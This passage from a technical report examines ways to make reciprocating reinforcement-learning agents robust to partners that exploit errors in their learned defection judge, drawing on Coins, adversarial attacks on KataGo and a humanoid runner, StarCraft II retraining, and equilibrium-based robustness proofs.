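A designer who expects partners to look for a judge's errors can try to correct them first, or limit how much a partner gains from those that remain. Researchers have tried a few such remedies on reciprocating agents, but the evidence on whether a correction still works when someone searches for errors again comes from competitive games.

### Training on off-path states

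To help a learned Q-function judge thefts in Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich added the training on cooperative, selfish and random play described earlier.

The debit assumes that both players cooperate after the move, but a player following this mixture often does something else. The training method allows for this by moving the estimate for each action towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of cooperating from the next state on, whatever the player actually did next. For example, if a random step takes the agent's coin, the network learns that the step earned a point and how much cooperation would have been worth afterwards.

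The resulting judge maintained cooperation in Coins, but Lerer and Peysakhovich report no scores for it. Coins is also a favourable case, because no coin is more than eight steps away and even clumsy play produces many thefts. If a profitable defection in a larger game took ten particular moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time, random play would produce it about once in a million attempts. A selfish policy reaches more of the useful states, but only those on the way to defections it already tends to make.

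Random play is also a poor test. In *You Shall Not Pass*, random opponents almost never beat the runner that Gleave and colleagues attacked, so a designer who tested the runner only against random opponents would have missed its weakness.

### Simulating the consequences

Rollouts don't use a Q-function, so they avoid the problem of a badly trained one. They also have the best test results of these remedies, since the selfish learner in Coins learned to cooperate with an agent that used them.

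Judging moves by simulation requires an accurate simulator and a lot of computation. Suppose the partner's total reward varies between simulated games with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 200 games in each of the two batches, the debit has a standard error of 0.1. If each game lasts 20 turns, the agent has to simulate 8,000 turns to judge one real move. Even then, the accumulated error across 250 harmless departures from the cooperative policy would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, not far below the threshold of 2 in the earlier examples. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take a hundred times as much simulation, and it would not correct errors in the simulated policies.

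Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest combining rollouts with a learned Q-function, but leave this to future work. One way would be to simulate a few turns and use the network to estimate the value of the rest. A theft that pays off within those turns would then get roughly the right score, while the score of a slower one would still depend on the network. Simulating only the moves that the network flags as possible defections would take less computation, but the agent would then never simulate a theft that the network scored at zero, so the blind spots would remain.

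### Checking predictions against rewards

An agent could also compare what its judge predicts with what it earns. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need both kinds of signal to solve social dilemmas. They tested each in a separate agent and did not build an agent that combined them.

In an invented example that combines a value check with an outcome check, each selfish act earns the partner 1 point and reduces the agent's score by 2 on average. The agent punishes if the total debit exceeds 2 (the value check) or if the agent has earned over 10 points less than it would expect with a cooperative partner (the outcome check).

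| Partner's behaviour | Total debit | Agent's shortfall | Check that leads to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six acts that the judge scores at 0.05 each; each costs the agent 2 points | 0.3 | 12 | Outcome |
| Three acts that the judge scores correctly; each has a 10% chance of costing the agent 20 points | 3 | 0, with 73% probability | Value |
| Five acts that the judge scores at 0.05 each; each costs the agent 2 points | 0.25 | 10 | Neither |

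In the last row, the partner gains 5 points and the agent loses 10. With only the value check, the partner could have committed 40 such acts and made the agent lose 80 points. The outcome check therefore makes the blind spot much less valuable, but doesn't remove it.

The 10-point limit is not firm. If the agent is 15 points ahead of expectations, the partner can commit twelve undervalued acts before the check reacts. The partner also goes unpunished for harm that arrives after the punishable part of the game ends. If the judge undervalued acts that also carried the 10% risk of a 20-point loss, the partner would commit about ten on average before one caused the agent any loss.

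Using two checks also produces more false accusations. If the value check wrongly flags an honest partner in 10% of games, the outcome check does so in 5%, and their errors are independent, then about 14.5% of honest partners would be punished. Punishing only partners flagged by both checks would reduce this to 0.5%, but a selfish partner could then avoid punishment by passing just one check.

### Stricter thresholds

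A lower threshold limits the damage from both rule slack and undervalued thefts, but random errors then push an honest partner's signed total above the threshold more often. The table extends the earlier calculation, which used 500 steps and a threshold of 2, to lower thresholds. The loss columns ignore the random errors and assume that the thief takes as many coins as it can without punishment and that the agent loses 2 points per theft.

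| Threshold | Chance of punishing the honest partner | Agent's loss if the judge scores thefts at 1 | Agent's loss if the judge scores thefts at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 36% | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 17% | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 2% | 10 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 1 cuts the loss from the blind spot by 40 points, but the agent then punishes most honest partners. If the judge scored thefts at zero, even the strictest threshold in the table would not help.

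Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a much stricter agent, Grim, which defects permanently once its partner makes a move that its own cooperative policy would not have chosen. Two Grim agents scored only 2 points each in Coins, compared with 63 for two approximate Markov tit-for-tat agents. A partner that always cooperated with Grim scored −56, while one that always defected scored 3. Grim classified harmless differences as defection so often that its partners had no reason to cooperate.

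Grim's failure shows that an agent can be almost impossible to exploit and still be useless for maintaining cooperation. It doesn't show how a slightly lower threshold would perform, because Grim is strict in more than one way. It compares moves instead of their values, and it never forgives.

The rule based on the agent's own rewards has a similar trade-off. Peysakhovich and Lerer set its threshold at the 10th percentile of the agent's total rewards in simulated cooperative games. If the threshold were at the 50th percentile, nearly half of honest partners would fall below it at any given time, apart from the small allowance that α adds.

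A strict agent may also switch policies too often. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe a game in which an agent cooperates by walking to one side of a room and defects by walking to the other. An agent that keeps switching may stay in the middle and earn nothing. They propose two thresholds, a lower one for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation. This reduces the switching, but a partner wrongly judged to have defected has to wait longer for the agent to cooperate again.

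### Training against exploiters

A more direct way to find errors is to train an exploiter against the agent, retrain the agent on the exploiter's behaviour, and repeat. None of the following experiments used a reciprocating agent, but they show how well this approach works when the attacker can adapt to the retrained agent.

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in *You Shall Not Pass* against the adversary that had beaten it. The adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. They trained another version against a mixture of both opponents. This version resisted the adversary about as well, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

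New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original had made the runner fall without touching it. The retraining had apparently removed one kind of confusion but left the runners vulnerable to newly trained adversaries.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defences for Go programs. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing cyclic groups, the loops of stones that the earlier adversary had exploited. The retrained program never lost to that adversary.

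The second defence alternated between attack and retraining for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the program's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which build up information from small neighbourhoods, might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large loops.

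The researchers then attacked each defended program again:

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Final adversary from the same process | 65,536 | 42% |
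| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In a new attack, the gift attack, the adversary led KataGo to give up two stones unnecessarily in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped KataGo from recapturing. Training this adversary took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

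These defences gave some protection. When the program searched 4,096 positions per move, the original adversary had beaten the undefended version 97% of the time. After nine rounds of retraining, the separately trained adversary hardly ever won at that level of search. But the adversary from the final round still won 42% of games against much deeper search.

All the adversaries in the nine-round experiment used cyclic groups, which differed in size, location and surrounding stones. Those differences matter little to a human defender, but the program had to learn many of the variations separately. A judge might likewise learn to recognise a theft from the left side of the board but still miss a similar one from the right.

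In the nine-round process, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against known ones. Finding attacks could be easier in Coins, where the board has far fewer arrangements than in Go. The designer could also use rollouts to calculate the correct debit for each theft an exploiter found, then add those examples to the Q-function's training data.

Even unlimited rounds of attack and retraining might not produce a robust player. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that alternating between the two need not settle on a stable policy, even in simple zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that always learns to beat its latest opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. KataGo avoided forgetting its earlier lessons because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds, but its adversaries kept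 finding new variations.

More recent results show a larger drop in ordinary performance. Peng and colleagues retrained a StarCraft II team against the bystanders that had disrupted it. The team's win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. (The paper's text and table name different maps for this test.) A judge retrained mainly on exploiters might likewise start to misclassify honest partners as defectors, so a designer would need to keep cooperative games in the training data and measure these errors after every round of retraining.

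*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests training against a wider range of strategies, or updating the victim while an attacker is still learning. For a reciprocating agent, the second approach would mean using a judge that keeps learning, which has the advantages and risks described earlier.

### Proofs of robustness

A proof could cover attacks that nobody has found yet. Guo and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium policy also guarantees it at least its equilibrium reward against any opponent. An opponent that could push that reward lower would gain by changing its policy, which the definition of an equilibrium rules out.

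Peng and colleagues prove that their training method, PATROL, approaches such an equilibrium in the limit of training, so a policy from a finite training run may still have weaknesses. In a small StarCraft II game, PATROL raised the victim's win rate under attack from 4% to 82%. The win rate fell to 38% after they changed the number of attackers and retrained them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attackers were third parties and the theorem covers only two-player games.

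The argument doesn't apply to social dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report, cooperating can leave a player with 0 points, while defecting always earns at least 1. The policy with the best worst case is therefore to defect in every round. Nobody can exploit such an agent, but it gives up the 3 points a round it could have earned with a reciprocating partner.

Liu and colleagues allow the two players' ordinary relationship to be cooperative or mixed, but still assume that an attacker tries to minimise the victim's reward. They define the most robust victim as the one that earns the most against the worst attack by a partner that misbehaves with probability ε at each step.

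Their basic method trains the attacker until it has found its best attack, updates the victim slightly, and repeats. Another version needs less computation because it updates both players together, but it gives the attacker a much larger learning rate so that it stays close to its best attack. The theorem uses learning rates proportional to δ⁴ for the attacker and δ⁸ for the victim to get within δ of the most robust result. If δ is 0.1 and the constants are equal, the attacker's rate is 10,000 times the victim's.

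Liu and colleagues prove that the average weakness of the policies produced during training comes within δ of the lowest possible after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game. Their method outputs one of these policies, chosen at random.

The proof assumes that each policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state, which a neural network doesn't do. It also assumes that games start in a wide enough range of states. If play often reaches states where games seldom start, the guaranteed training time becomes very long, and if games never start there, it may become infinite.

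That second condition would be awkward for a reciprocating agent. Its policy depends on the accumulated debit, so the debit has to be part of the state, but real games always start with a debit of zero. To satisfy the condition, the designer would have to start some training games with a nonzero debit, and some of those in the middle of a punishment phase.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in Kuhn poker, a very small card game, and in simulated robot sumo. In sumo, attackers trained against the finished policies did worse than those trained against policies from ordinary self-play. The policies were also more robust when the attacker's degree of control differed from that in training.

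But the most robust policy by this definition may not be cooperative. If the partner's ordinary policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to cooperate, the victim earns most by always defecting, whatever the value of ε. Limiting the attacker's control therefore doesn't by itself give the victim a reason to cooperate. A proof for reciprocating agents would have to use an objective that rewards sustained cooperation and consider partners that maximise their own reward. Liu and colleagues leave several independent, self-interested attackers to future work.
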